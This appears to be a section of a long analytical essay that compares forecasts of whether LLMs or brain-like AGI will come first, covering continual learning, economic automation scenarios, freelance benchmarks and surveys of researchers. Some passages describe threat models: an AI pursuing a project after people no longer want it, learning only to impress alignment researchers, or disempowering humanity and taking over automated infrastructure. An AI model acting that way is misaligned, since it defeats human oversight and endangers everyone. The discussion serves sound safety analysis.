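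That last point limits what the result can show about the order of arrival. *ARC-AGI-3* said in March that machines capable of highly efficient adaptation leading to major innovations were "still well outside our reach". Astra's games don't amount to major innovation, but going from almost no success to beating most people took only six months. If OpenAI did this by improving a familiar kind of LLM, the result is strong evidence that missing abilities can arrive without a new learning algorithm. If Astra contains a new ingredient, LLMs may have needed one after all, and a leading company found it.

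### New results in mathematics

Another complaint was that LLMs couldn't discover anything. The clearest evidence against this comes from mathematics, even apart from the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which dates from the 1970s. The conjecture is that any network of points and lines has a set of closed loops that together use every line exactly twice, provided the network has no "bridge", meaning a line whose removal would cut off part of it. In a cube, for example, the borders of the six faces form such a set, since each edge belongs to two faces.

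The same model could prove a conjecture that mathematicians had failed to settle for decades, yet it scored only 7.8% on games that untrained people could solve. Much of the gap came from the lost reasoning, but the two tasks also test different abilities. The model had been trained on an enormous amount of relevant mathematics, while each game required it to learn from its own actions.

*ARC-AGI-3*, much like Byrnes, says that AI succeeds where knowledge already exists and results can be checked exactly. Mathematics meets both conditions, so although the new proofs refute the claim that LLMs can only repeat what people have written, they don't show whether an LLM could build a new field whose basic concepts nobody had taught it.

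Byrnes based his view that mathematicians can quickly absorb LLMs' results mainly on the unit distance conjecture. He believed that the model's reasoning on the Jacobian conjecture was unpublished, and that mathematicians were therefore puzzled about how it had found the answer. Without that reasoning, it is hard to tell whether the answer came from a new idea or a clever combination of old ones.

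### Tests of learning that lasts

The games come closest to a direct test of continual learning, because later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. Astra can learn these ideas and use them without changing its weights, so notes and preserved reasoning can allow some of the learning that Byrnes thought required new weights. But the designers meant each game to take people about 20 minutes, and Byrnes's argument is about learning that continues for years.

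Some systems do change their weights while solving a problem. In the 2024 ARC Prize contest, the breakthrough technique was *test-time training*, in which a model briefly trains on the examples in the puzzle it is solving. This raised the best score on the original ARC test's private puzzles to 53.5%. Learning during use for years is harder than learning for one puzzle, because new learning tends to overwrite old.

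Neuroscience has already suggested a remedy for that problem. When a mouse learns a task, some connections between its neurons grow larger and then change less easily. Hassabis and colleagues describe a 2017 algorithm, *elastic weight consolidation*, that similarly makes a network's important weights harder to change, by pulling them back toward the values that suited the old task.

Suppose one weight works best at 0 for an old task and at 10 for a new one, and the error on each task is the square of the distance from its best value. If the old task counts *k* times as much as the new one, the weight settles at

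w = 10 / (1 + k)

With no spring, *k* is 0 and the weight moves to 10, so the network forgets the old task. With *k* at 4, the weight stops at 2, which protects the old task but leaves the new one poorly learned. A large network can often avoid this conflict by using other weights for the new task, but a network that keeps learning for years will have more and more weights that it can't move without harming its performance on earlier tasks.

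Nine years after that algorithm appeared, Zador and colleagues still list continual learning among the abilities AI lacks. They regard searchable documents, longer memories for text and occasional retraining as workarounds. They may underestimate these workarounds because they wrote before Astra's results. Still, nobody has shown an LLM steadily mastering an unfamiliar profession over months of work.

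A better test would join a hundred games into one long course, with each game depending on concepts from many earlier ones. Researchers could compare a model that only takes notes with one that also updates its weights. If Byrnes is right, the notes-only model should keep up at first and then fall further and further behind.

### The rival laboratories

Several groups are working on designs that depend less on predicting text, and they differ in how closely they follow the brain.

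LeCun's company, AMI Labs, is developing systems that learn a model of the world. Zador and colleagues describe his method, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, as predicting future states in an abstract form instead of every pixel or word. Such a system might predict that a falling glass will break without predicting where each splinter will land. Zador and colleagues compare the method to how infants learn, first by watching and then by acting.

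LeCun has long given reinforcement learning (RL) a minor role. In 2016 he compared intelligence to a cake, with learning by prediction as the cake and RL as the cherry on top, according to RLHF Book's *Lecture 5*. Yet his 2022 design for an autonomous machine also had built-in costs, a critic that learns to predict them and an actor that plans. These closely match the innate drives, Thought Assessors and planning cortex in Byrnes's theory, so a complete version of LeCun's design would be brain-like in Byrnes's sense.

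David Silver, who led work on AlphaZero at DeepMind, has founded Ineffable Intelligence to develop systems that learn from experience through RL. This is closer to Byrnes's idea of how AGI will arrive, because such a system would have to discover things for itself instead of absorbing them from human text. It would not need to draw on neuroscience. Byrnes worries most about the motives of this kind of system.

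The Thousand Brains Project follows the anatomy most closely. It is based on Jeff Hawkins's theory that thousands of small columns in the cortex each learn models of objects and then combine their estimates. The theory is mainly about how the cortex models the world, and much less about what motivates an animal. The Astera Institute, where Byrnes works, has a neuroscience programme that could help explain the biology without producing an AGI itself.

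None of these groups has a general-purpose system that competes with the leading LLMs. This makes it less likely that one of them will reach AGI within the next year or so. It is much weaker evidence about the next ten years, because AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence are young companies and Byrnes expects brain-like systems to look unimpressive until late in their development.

Zador and colleagues, who are enthusiastic about brain-inspired AI, also present it as unfinished research. Their paper, which grew out of a 2025 workshop of about seventy researchers and officials, sets out a roadmap for the coming decade. They want alternatives to be ready whether today's approach stalls "in three years or in fifteen". If it took fifteen years to stall, LLMs would have a lot of time to reach AGI first.

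### Where the next breakthrough might come from

Zador and colleagues argue that scaling up an old design never produced the next one, and that universities supplied the new ideas, which companies then scaled up. The transformer fits this account only partly. Researchers at Google introduced it in 2017, although an academic group had published an important form of its attention mechanism three years earlier. Attention also shows how loosely an AI design can be related to neuroscience. The brain concentrates on some inputs and neglects others, but an engineer couldn't work out how to build a transformer from that fact alone.

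There have been too few breakthroughs in AI to forecast reliably whether the next will come from neuroscience. If we count four (the artificial neuron, convolutional networks, temporal-difference learning and the transformer) and judge that only the first came mainly from neuroscience, the 95% confidence interval for neuroscience's true share runs from under 1% to about 81%, even if we treat the four as a random sample. Crediting neuroscience with convolutional networks too would change the interval but make it no more useful for predicting the next breakthrough.

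The record is more informative about what happens to a good idea after someone finds it. *ARC-AGI-3* gives the history of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Researchers first added this to existing models from outside. OpenAI then developed it internally and released o1, which has the reasoning built in. Preserved reasoning and automatic summaries now seem to be following the same path. Companies didn't have to abandon LLMs to use any of these ideas.

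A method for continual learning might spread in the same way. If a small laboratory published one that worked with existing models, the large companies would probably add it to their LLMs within months. That favours LLMs, or hybrids descended from them, over a separate design. The main exception would be an algorithm that worked only when a system learned everything from scratch, as Byrnes thinks the cortex does, because it would be hard to add to an LLM.

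Chollet's first test lasted about five years and his third about six months, but this trend doesn't mean that any remaining weakness will disappear even sooner. Designers mostly build tests that people can finish in minutes, because longer ones are expensive to run. These short tests give AI companies a clear score to improve. The companies get much less feedback on abilities that take years to show, such as building a business or founding a science, so LLMs could beat every short test and still lack those abilities.

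### Whether more RL blurs the line

Byrnes distinguishes brain-like systems from others mainly by whether they use model-based reinforcement learning (RL). LLM developers now use much more RL than they did when he first drew this distinction, so their systems might eventually qualify as brain-like.

*RL in Name Only?* argues that the usual way of applying reinforcement learning (RL) to LLMs hardly needs RL methods. In chess, the opponent replies to each move, so a player has to learn how the opponent responds. When an LLM writes the answer to a mathematics problem, each step only adds another fragment to the text so far. There is no outside world to explore or predict, and simpler training on the model's successful answers might work as well.

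That criticism applies less to agents. If an LLM runs a program and gets an unexpected error, or clicks on part of a game and a wall moves, the world has produced a response that the model didn't write. The more companies train LLMs on such tasks, the closer the training comes to RL as an animal experiences it. RLHF Book suggests that, for agents, RL may no longer be the small part of training that LeCun compared to the cherry on a cake, at least in the computing it uses.

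By Byrnes's standard, Astra had one important part of a brain-like agent but lacked others. In its games, it worked out how an unfamiliar world behaved, wrote down a model of it, and used that model to choose its actions, which is model-based planning in a practical sense. But as far as the published results show, the new model existed in Astra's notes and reasoning, not in its weights. Nor did Astra have anything like an innate drive that kept rewarding it and reshaping its values as it played.

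Training can also obscure where an ability came from. Developers often have one model find solutions by RL and then train another to imitate them. The second model learns by imitation, but the solutions it imitates came from a search for reward. Byrnes would count this as RL, and that seems right for his purposes, because the danger he sees comes from selecting behaviour for its success, regardless of how a later model acquires it.

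For engineers who worry about motives, a system's class therefore matters less than how much reward has shaped its behaviour and whether it keeps learning from reward in use. An LLM that was heavily shaped by reward and kept learning a great deal from it in use would pose many of the problems Byrnes expects from brain-like AGI, even if nobody had studied the brain to build it. Work on better reward functions could then become useful before brain-like AGI arrived, but only if engineers could adapt the social drives it proposes to a machine that had already acquired most of its knowledge from human text.

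## Whether economies could be automated before brain-like AGI exists

Machines could do most of the world's work even if none of them were generally intelligent. One program might keep a firm's accounts and another design its products, while a few people decided what the firm should make. By Byrnes's standard neither program would be an AGI, because people would still keep the larger project on course. If systems descended from LLMs were doing most of the world's work before brain-like AGI was built, brain-like AGI would arrive in a very different economy from today's.

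### Machines as workers, people as consumers

The Autofac scenario takes its name from a 1955 story by Philip K. Dick, in which self-replicating factories supply an endless stream of consumer goods. The scenario's proposer, borrowing from Byrnes's theory, gives about 70% odds that nobody will work out how to build a Steering Subsystem within five years, so that AI remains a tool with no wants of its own. Such tools would have work to do only if people wanted things, and people would drive the economy as consumers.

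On this forecast, AI can do almost all mental work within about three years. Almost all physical work follows a year or two later, once manufacturers have made enough robots. Many companies then need only one to three people to steer them, and total output doubles every one to three years. Some people still work as executives, investors, judges or police, or in jobs where customers want a human, such as nursing. Most of the rest live on a basic income that governments fund by investing in companies. This era lasts five to ten years and probably ends when somebody builds an AGI.

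The proposer calls this an informal model, and its dates come from extending current trends. The scenario also depends on the AI tools remaining under human control. Companies already train LLMs by reinforcement learning to finish long tasks, and a system that is good at this might continue a project after people no longer want the result.

### AI as a set of services

K. Eric Drexler gives a more developed version in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He treats advanced AI as a growing collection of services that together could do whatever an AGI could do, and calls them comprehensive AI services. A translation service, for example, takes in one text and returns another. Translating well may require a great deal of knowledge about psychology or chemistry, but that knowledge doesn't give the service long-term plans. One service would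 develop new services by finding out what a client wants, building a system, testing it and improving it after complaints.

Drexler expects the services to come first because AI developers already automate parts of their own research. He supposes that improving AI can gradually take over any human task, including the rest of that research. Research would then speed up step by step, without the conceptual breakthroughs that he thinks AGI requires. By the time anyone could build an AGI, it would have little to add.

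The argument holds only if AI can take over any human task in this way, and Byrnes rejects the idea that LLMs can. When Jeff Bezos founded Amazon in 1994, he couldn't have listed the tasks of running a modern cloud-computing business, because no such business existed. Byrnes concludes that a program that could do everything Bezos had ever done would still lack his most valuable ability, working out what to do next.

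Pooled learning is Drexler's partial answer. If 10,000 copies of a bookkeeping program each work for a day, developers can train the next version on 27 years of combined experience. The service improves even though no single copy learns anything lasting. This avoids some of the difficulty with fixed weights, provided that the copies face similar problems, as self-driving cars do. A founder's knowledge of one unusual company is much harder to pool. Services could therefore do most of the work in an economy and still leave people the jobs that Byrnes uses as his test.

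### Copied brains

In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson imagines workers called "ems", which are whole brain emulations, or running copies of particular people's brains. Scientific American's *When Simulations Replace Reality* reports that Hanson thinks engineers would need cheap computers, brain scans with enough spatial and chemical detail, and models of how each kind of brain cell processes signals. He expects all of these within roughly a century. Engineers wouldn't have to understand how the brain thinks, just as they can run old software on a new computer by imitating the old machine, without understanding the software.

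Employers could train one em and copy it a million times. In an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Hanson said that most ems would be copies of the best few hundred humans and would typically run at 1,000 times human speed. Their wages would barely cover the cost of running them. Humans would all have to retire, though collectively they would be rich. The economy might double every few weeks.

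Econlib (2016) objected that monthly doubling is an extraordinary claim and that Hanson lacks the extraordinary evidence it needs. The objection is fair, but the growth rate greatly affects how long people would have before the next kind of AI. The world economy now doubles about every 15 years, so ten doublings would take about 150 years, compared with ten months at one doubling a month. If brain-like AGI were ten doublings of research away, the age of em would end in less than a year, although the ems would have experienced centuries.

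Ems would also change the value-learning problem, because each would start with the motives of the person it was copied from. Developers would need to choose that person carefully, but they wouldn't have to write a reward function for sympathy. But of these routes to an automated economy, copying brains looks the least likely to come first, because nobody can yet scan and run a human brain, while LLMs already do paid work.

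### An AGI in a world like today's

Byrnes expects almost the opposite of Hanson's transformed economy. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he predicts that brain-like AI will go from unimpressive to superintelligent before it is widely used. Developers would need only a few chips, so they would have little need for revenue from customers. Their engineers would do better to spend a month building a much stronger version than preparing the current one for sale. Safety worries might also delay a release. LLMs would be cheaper and more common by then, and an early brain-like system might be earning money in robotics, but ordinary life would look familiar.

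Some people who expect gradual progress look for world output to double over four years, growing by about 19% a year, as a warning before it first doubles in a single year. Byrnes doesn't expect this warning. His reasons explain why *brain-like* systems would stay out of the economy until late, but LLMs could still automate a great deal in the meantime. To rule that out, he has to rely on his separate belief that LLMs lack an essential part of intelligence.

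In July 2026, Byrnes asked whether autonomous AIs would eventually found and run almost all companies. He agrees that humans will always be better at this than LLMs. But he says a more powerful kind of AI could study a business for the equivalent of 240 hours a day, and its owner could run as many copies as there were chips.

Drexler thinks leaders would have little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI, because the stakes are high, speed matters less than in battle, and people can judge an AI's advice before they follow it. Byrnes answers that somebody will prefer starting 100,000 good businesses at once to running one. That person could let AIs find the opportunities and staff the companies, then spend the profits on more chips. A law requiring human directors wouldn't stop this, since a person could sign whatever the AI decided. *Looking back from 2041*, an imagined history, describes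 a gradual version in which people keep the required titles but leave more and more of the work to AI.

Byrnes makes the stronger case about incentives, because one owner's caution doesn't restrain a competitor. But the same incentives apply to LLMs as soon as they can manage a business tolerably well. One reader of his post thought they already could, because layers of human managers with conflicting interests waste so much of what a company knows. A company could test this cheaply by letting an LLM run one division. Byrnes doubts that AIs will end up running most companies, because he thinks they are more likely to kill or disempower people and have no further use for companies.

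### How much the last tenth of the work matters

Even very capable AI would probably leave some work to people at first. Suppose 100 people run a small economy, and AI learns to do the work of 90 of them instantly. The other 10 do work that AI can't do at all. If each unit of output still requires as much of that work as before, output can rise only if more people do it. When all 90 displaced workers move across, 100 people are doing what 10 did, and output is ten times as high. Faster machines can't raise it any further. In general,

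highest possible output = present output ÷ share of work that machines can't do

Tenfold is the most this economy can gain, and it will gain less if some displaced workers can't do the remaining jobs:

| Work that becomes instantaneous | Output if all displaced workers move | Output if half of them move | Output if none of them move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 1.5 times | No change |
| 90% | 10 times | 5.5 times | No change |
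| 99% | 100 times | 50.5 times | No change |

Beyond a certain point, making the machines faster adds little to output. If AI did the 90% only ten times as fast as people, output could still rise 5.3-fold, over half of what infinitely fast machines would allow.

The limit holds only as long as machines can't do the remaining work, people can't do it faster, and nobody finds a way to do without it. A drug that makes an operation unnecessary, for example, removes the need for a surgeon. People can also change what they buy, since someone can watch many more films without getting more haircuts. The limit is hardest to escape when many products depend on the same slow step, such as a two-year safety trial or a signature that the law requires from a human.

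Leaving 10% of the work to humans wouldn't prevent most of the growth in the Autofac scenario. If output doubled every one to three years, it would rise tenfold in three to ten years, about as long as the whole era is supposed to last. Ems and brain-like AGIs could do the last tenth themselves, so human labour wouldn't limit them, though energy and construction time still would.

Everyone in the 100-person example can also keep a job after machines take over nine-tenths of the old work, so low unemployment is poor evidence that an economy has *not* been automated. Output per worker is a better guide, since it rises tenfold in the example.

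### From 2.5% to 41.3% of freelance projects

The most direct evidence about ability comes from paid freelance work. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) assembled 240 projects, most of them bought from freelancers on Upwork. Each project has a written brief, the files needed for the job and the work a professional delivered. The projects span fields including architecture, game development, animation and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, and some took more than 100 hours.

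An AI agent gets the brief and files and has to produce the finished work. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI does at least as well as the professional. Evaluators agreed with each other more than 94% of the time.

The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. By July 2026 the best score had reached 16.1%, according to Import AI (2026). In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, more than sixteen times the best score in October 2025, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

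A rise like this can suddenly make AI worth using. Suppose a client lets the AI try first, spends an hour checking the result and pays a person to do the whole job if the AI has failed. Ignoring the cost of running the AI, a typical 11.5-hour project then takes

1 + (share of failures × 11.5) hours of human time

At a 2.5% success rate, that comes to 12.2 hours, so the client would save time by not using the AI. At 41.3% it comes to 7.8 hours, a saving of about a third. The AI starts saving time once it succeeds on about 9% of projects, which the best agents passed sometime between October 2025 and July 2026. If checking took five hours, however, even a 41.3% success rate wouldn't save time.

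The automation rate also counts a cheap project as much as an expensive one. Suppose eight of ten projects cost $200 and two cost $2,360, so that the median and average nearly match the index's. If an AI does four of the cheap ones for $10 each, its automation rate is 40%, but the total bill falls by only 12%. Mazeika and colleagues track this fall in cost separately and call it "autoflation".

The index leaves out physical work, projects that require talking to the client, and work whose results take a long time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. Brand and Burnham (2026) conclude in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in such tests are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could automate whole professions. Work that involves dealing with people or waiting for results is also the most likely to become a bottleneck. A score of 100%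 would therefore show that machines could do a large part of remote work, but not how much that would raise output.

### What businesses have done with it

Businesses have changed much less than the scores. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, finds that US firms are adopting AI rapidly but most still use it lightly or not at all.

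Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that generative AI reached close to 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. But trying a chatbot is much easier than reorganizing a company around one, and a machine that can do a job may cost more than the person who does it now.

If Byrnes is right that brain-like AGI could learn each new job without engineers adapting it, the slow adoption of LLMs is weak evidence about how fast brain-like AGI would spread.

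The effects on employment also look small and somewhat mixed so far. Carollo and colleagues report some evidence that AI is affecting people early in their careers and a few narrow occupations, and they think most of the transition is still to come. These effects are easy to miss in counts of layoffs because a company can hire fewer beginners instead.

Companies attributed more than 100,000 job cuts to AI in the first half of 2026, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas figures cited in the Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live*. That is less than 0.1% of US jobs. The count could be too low because many companies don't give a reason for their cuts, or too high because companies may prefer blaming AI to admitting weak sales.

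AI's clearest economy-wide effect so far comes from building data centres. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) estimates that this had raised US GDP by about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026. Spending was above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but Furman assumes that three-quarters of this extra spending went on imports, which don't add to GDP. Including the effect of the stock-market boom brings the total to about 0.6%.

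These figures measure what people spend because of AI, not the work AI does. Furman describes the signs of higher productivity as "debatable and not large". Carollo and colleagues also find only small effects on productivity and think the recent rise in productivity growth probably began for other reasons. They did most of their analysis in June 2026, when the best score on the freelance index was at most 16.1%.

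The US economy is therefore growing far more slowly than the 19% a year that would mark a gradual transition to AGI. This is evidence against automation already being far advanced, but it is much weaker evidence about the next five years, because the systems that can do a large share of freelance projects are only months old.

### How earlier automation would change the alignment problem

A society in which machines did most of the work could afford far more brain research and would have AI to help with it. LLMs could search the neuroscience literature for clues about social drives, design experiments and analyse recordings. Drexler expects AI services to help with controlling AGI too. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes welcomes any help LLMs can give but warns that an AI may only learn to impress people, who can be impressed by alignment ideas that don't work. Experiments offer some protection against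 this. For example, if a theory is wrong about which cells make a mouse seek company, switching those cells off will reveal the mistake.

In an automated economy, a badly motivated AGI would also have more machines to use. Today, an AGI that killed everyone would have to keep power stations and chip factories running without human workers. Byrnes thinks it could manage this after very little preparation. In an automated economy, machines would already be running the factories and maintaining the grid, so much of that preparation would be done. If a few owners controlled most of those machines, there might be nobody powerful enough to make the owners test an AGI properly before using it.

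Drexler hopes that AI security services would by then be good enough to hold an AGI in check. Widespread AI might also leave an AGI less to exploit, for example by securing vulnerable computers and finding profitable trades first. Byrnes replies that a more capable AI can find more opportunities, so an economy with nothing left for a mediocre AI to exploit could still offer a superintelligence a great deal. His objection is strongest if AI abilities jump suddenly. If they rise in many small steps, each generation of defences has a better chance of stopping the next generation of attackers.

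Earlier automation could also leave less time to prepare, because AI that speeds up research on human drives would speed up the search for the cortex's learning algorithm too. The bottleneck calculation suggests that the search for the algorithm might speed up more. Suppose, with invented figures, that at today's pace researchers would need ten years to work out the drives behind human kindness and fifteen to find the learning algorithm. Half of the work on drives is animal experiments that nobody can hurry, since mice need time to grow up and form attachments, but only a tenth of the work on the algorithm is slow in this way. If AI makes the rest instantaneous, the drives take five years and the algorithm takes a year and a half.

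Researchers would then understand the drives three and a half years after the algorithm, instead of five years before it. A richer society could run many animal experiments at once, which would help when the experiments don't depend on each other's results. When they do, the only way to save time is to start the slow experiments before AI has sped up everything else.

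## Forecasts and surveys of researchers

The fifteen years allowed for finding the cortex's learning algorithm in that example is an invented figure, but it falls in the middle of Byrnes's forecast. In *Foom & Doom 1* (June 2025), he guesses that a new kind of AI, which he expects to be brain-like, will reach superintelligence in "probably 5 to 25 years", or between 2030 and 2050. He doesn't rule out an earlier or later date.

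Byrnes defends the early end of his forecast by pointing out that GPT-4 came out in 2023, only five years after the first LLMs. In those years developers had to build huge data centres and train a large pool of experts, which he thinks the next kind of AI won't require. He defends the late end by noting that simple ideas can take decades to find. He doubts that anyone will succeed within five years, based on his own impression of current research. He also thinks the exact date matters little for what people should do now, since they already plan 25 years ahead for retirement and infrastructure.

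In *What's the problem & Why work on it now?*, Byrnes estimates a well above 50% chance that AGI will be brain-like enough for his work to apply. This estimate depends on his demanding definition of AGI.

### Forecasts from late 2026

In 2025, Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, told the Limitless Podcast that there was a 60% chance of AGI by 2040. Early in 2026, he would still have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but by November he had changed his mind. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) predicts that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

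The recent results in mathematics and evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research did much to persuade him. METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was making progress on well-scoped tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, and that its use of AI probably explained most of the increase. Anthropic reported that its model Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

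Patel argues that AI research suits LLMs better than mathematics does, because mathematicians want to understand why something is true, whereas AI companies mainly want methods that work. A tireless search through combinations of known ideas is therefore more valuable to AI companies. This is a good argument that existing systems will improve rapidly, but a weaker one that LLMs will find the cortex's algorithm, because progress toward it may be hard to measure.

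In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel says he has argued for a year and a half that today's models lack basic learning abilities, and he rejects the idea that GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work. He expects automated research to produce AI without such limits. That AI could turn out to be brain-like in Byrnes's sense, so Patel and Byrnes may disagree more about whether LLMs can invent superintelligence than about what it requires.

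Two weeks after his essay, Patel hosted a discussion between Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027* (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, 2026). They disagree mainly about whether better AI would use the same chips and data more efficiently to build still better AI, repeating the cycle until years of progress take months. Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance of happening within three years, and Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%.

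Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, but he also sees about a 20% chance that such an explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. If that AI would bring full automation, his forecast implies roughly a 20% chance of full automation before 2029, 30% between then and 2040, and 50% later. A 2025 podcast episode with Erdil was titled *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, which suggests that his expected date has moved earlier too, though a title is poor evidence of anyone's median.

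Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes an even more urgent forecast. The table gives it beside the others:

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes, June 2025 | Superintelligence from a new, probably brain-like, kind of AI | Probably 2030 to 2050 |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030 |
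| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | Full automation of AI research | Slightly more likely than not in 2027 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Even odds by 2040 |
| Christiano, November 2026 | Superintelligence that could overthrow the government, if nobody slows down | 1 in 3 within a year |

Only Byrnes's forecast concerns a particular kind of AI. The forecasters also have unusually strong interests in the subject, so their views don't show what AI researchers in general expect.

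Some of Erdil's predictions will be easy to check. He expects that by 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on the video-game store Steam, and robots will be able to do simple jobs such as folding laundry at about human speed.

### What the AAAI survey asked

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a study of the field's future in March 2025. AAAI (2025) drew on a panel of 24 experienced researchers and a survey of its wider community, which received 475 responses. About 67% of the respondents worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. The study's introduction doesn't give the response rate or the number of people invited.

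In the best-known result, 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. News reports made this sound broader and firmer than it was. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* described the question as one about scaling up LLMs and applied the 76% to all 475 respondents.

But respondents chose which themes to answer questions about. Slightly over 55% chose reasoning, 36% chose the theme covered in *AI Perception vs. Reality*, and 31% chose embodied AI (robots and other agents that act in an environment). If the share who answered the AGI questions was in the same range, the 76% represents between about 110 and 200 people.

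The wording is also compatible with LLMs coming first. Someone who expected AGI to be an LLM with a new kind of memory could reasonably say that scaling up current approaches wouldn't be enough. The Decoder reports that the panel found current systems weak at long-term planning, unable to learn continuously, and without humanlike memory for events. Byrnes would agree with much of that list, but so could a researcher who expects engineers to fix each weakness within an LLM.

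The question closest to brain-like design was whether ideas about embodiment from psychology, neuroscience or philosophy are helpful for developing embodied AI. Of those who answered, 80% agreed, which does not imply that they expect AGI to use the brain's algorithms.

61.8% of respondents also said that symbolic AI, which applies explicit rules to symbols, would have to make up at least half of the technology for human-level reasoning. This suggests that many had symbolic AI in mind as the alternative to LLMs, so doubts about LLMs shouldn't be counted as support for brain-like AGI.

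The survey seems to clash with Byrnes's estimate that over 95% of people in AI safety and governance expect LLMs to develop smoothly into superintelligence. His figure is an impression. He illustrates it by opening a forum for alignment research and scrolling through 20 posts before finding one that didn't assume this. He adds that many of these people would agree, if asked directly, that AI's algorithms might change in important ways, but that they answer every other question as if no change were coming. The same researcher could therefore fit either the survey's result or Byrnes's estimate, depending on the question.

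### How wording can move a date by decades

In a much larger survey, answers depended strongly on the question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the survey, which Katja Grace and colleagues conducted in October 2023 among researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. They received 2,778 responses, from about 15% of the people they contacted.

Some respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. Others estimated when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, and their forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116. The dates differ by 69 years, although they should be close because an occupation is made up of tasks. Neither group was asked what kind of AI would do the work.

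The forecast for tasks moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047, between two surveys a year apart. The 2047 forecast predates most of the progress described in earlier sections, so it may not reflect what researchers believe now.

Imagining the Digital Future's *thoughts on artificial general intelligence* reports on another group, surveyed in autumn 2023. Of the 328 experts and analysts who took part, 231 answered questions about whether AI with humanlike general intelligence would arrive by 2040, and they split almost evenly.

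### Turning brain computation into a date

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*, estimates how much computing it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy, and then when someone could afford that much. Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, was trying to avoid relying on experts' hunches about dates.

The "anchors" are comparisons with biology. If a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, then 30 years of learning, or about 10⁹ seconds, takes about 10²⁴ operations. At the high end, Cotra estimated that all the nervous systems in evolutionary history had performed about 10⁴¹ operations. Her forecast gave most weight to anchors in between, which combined the brain's computing power with evidence about how much training neural networks need.

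She then projected how quickly developers would be able to afford more:

affordable training = money spent × computing per dollar × efficiency of the algorithms

Suppose AGI needs a million times as much computation as developers can afford today, which is about 20 doublings. If the amount they can afford doubles every year, they will get there in 20 years, and if it doubles every six months, in 10. If the estimated requirement is a thousand times too high, or about 10 doublings, the forecast will be 10 years too late in the first case and 5 years too late in the second.

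Cotra's median was about 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040. The original forecast now looks slow partly because it assumed better algorithms would halve the computing needed for a given result every two to three years. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that for language models the computing needed had halved about every eight months. Over ten years, training would become 16 times as efficient if the computing needed halved every two and a half years, and about 33,000 times as efficient if it halved every eight months.

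The lifetime anchor was a poor forecast for LLMs. GPT-4's training used about 20 times as many operations as the lifetime figure above, and GPT-4 was not an AGI by Byrnes's standard. Perhaps the estimate for the brain was too low, or perhaps GPT-4 learned much less efficiently than a child does. Byrnes believes the second explanation, so he can still treat a human lifetime as a rough guide to how much computing brain-like AGI would need. But his forecast depends on when researchers will find the right algorithm, and nobody can predict that from an amount of computing.

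Cotra's method also mostly left out the possibility that AI would speed up AI research, which Patel's and Kokotajlo's forecasts depend on. She used the brain to estimate how much computing AI would need, and her date applies to any kind of AI that this much computing makes possible, not only brain-like AI.

### How far away a copied brain is

The *State of Brain Emulation Report* (2025) reviews developments since Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published their 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation. It divides the work into recording the activity of neurons, mapping their connections, and simulating the brain with a body.

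Nobody has built a simulation that reproduces everything the roundworm *C. elegans* does, although it has only 302 neurons and biologists published a map of their connections in 1986. The map shows which neurons connect but leaves out much about how strongly they affect each other and how chemical signals change their behaviour.

The fruit fly's brain, which researchers have also mapped, has about 140,000 neurons. A mouse's has about 500 times as many, and a human's has about 1,200 times as many as a mouse's. AI could speed up the mapping considerably, but scientists would still need recordings from living brains to learn how the mapped neurons behave. These obstacles are a good reason not to expect Hanson's ems soon, but they have little bearing on when brain-like AGI will arrive, since that doesn't require a copied brain.

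### Why the dates don't give an order

Two researchers could both forecast AGI in 2040 but disagree about which kind will come first. One might expect LLMs to get there with a few additions, while the other might expect LLMs to stall and a brain-like design to replace them. The average of their forecasts would still be 2040 and would not show this disagreement.

The events in these forecasts also differ in difficulty. AI could exceed every human expert before companies had built enough robots to automate physical work, so Patel's forecast of 2030 and Erdil's of 2040 could both be right. An economy could be mostly automated well before either event if people kept a few essential jobs. Surveys about what machines *could* do don't measure when businesses will use them. Grace and colleagues, for example, told respondents to ignore adoption.

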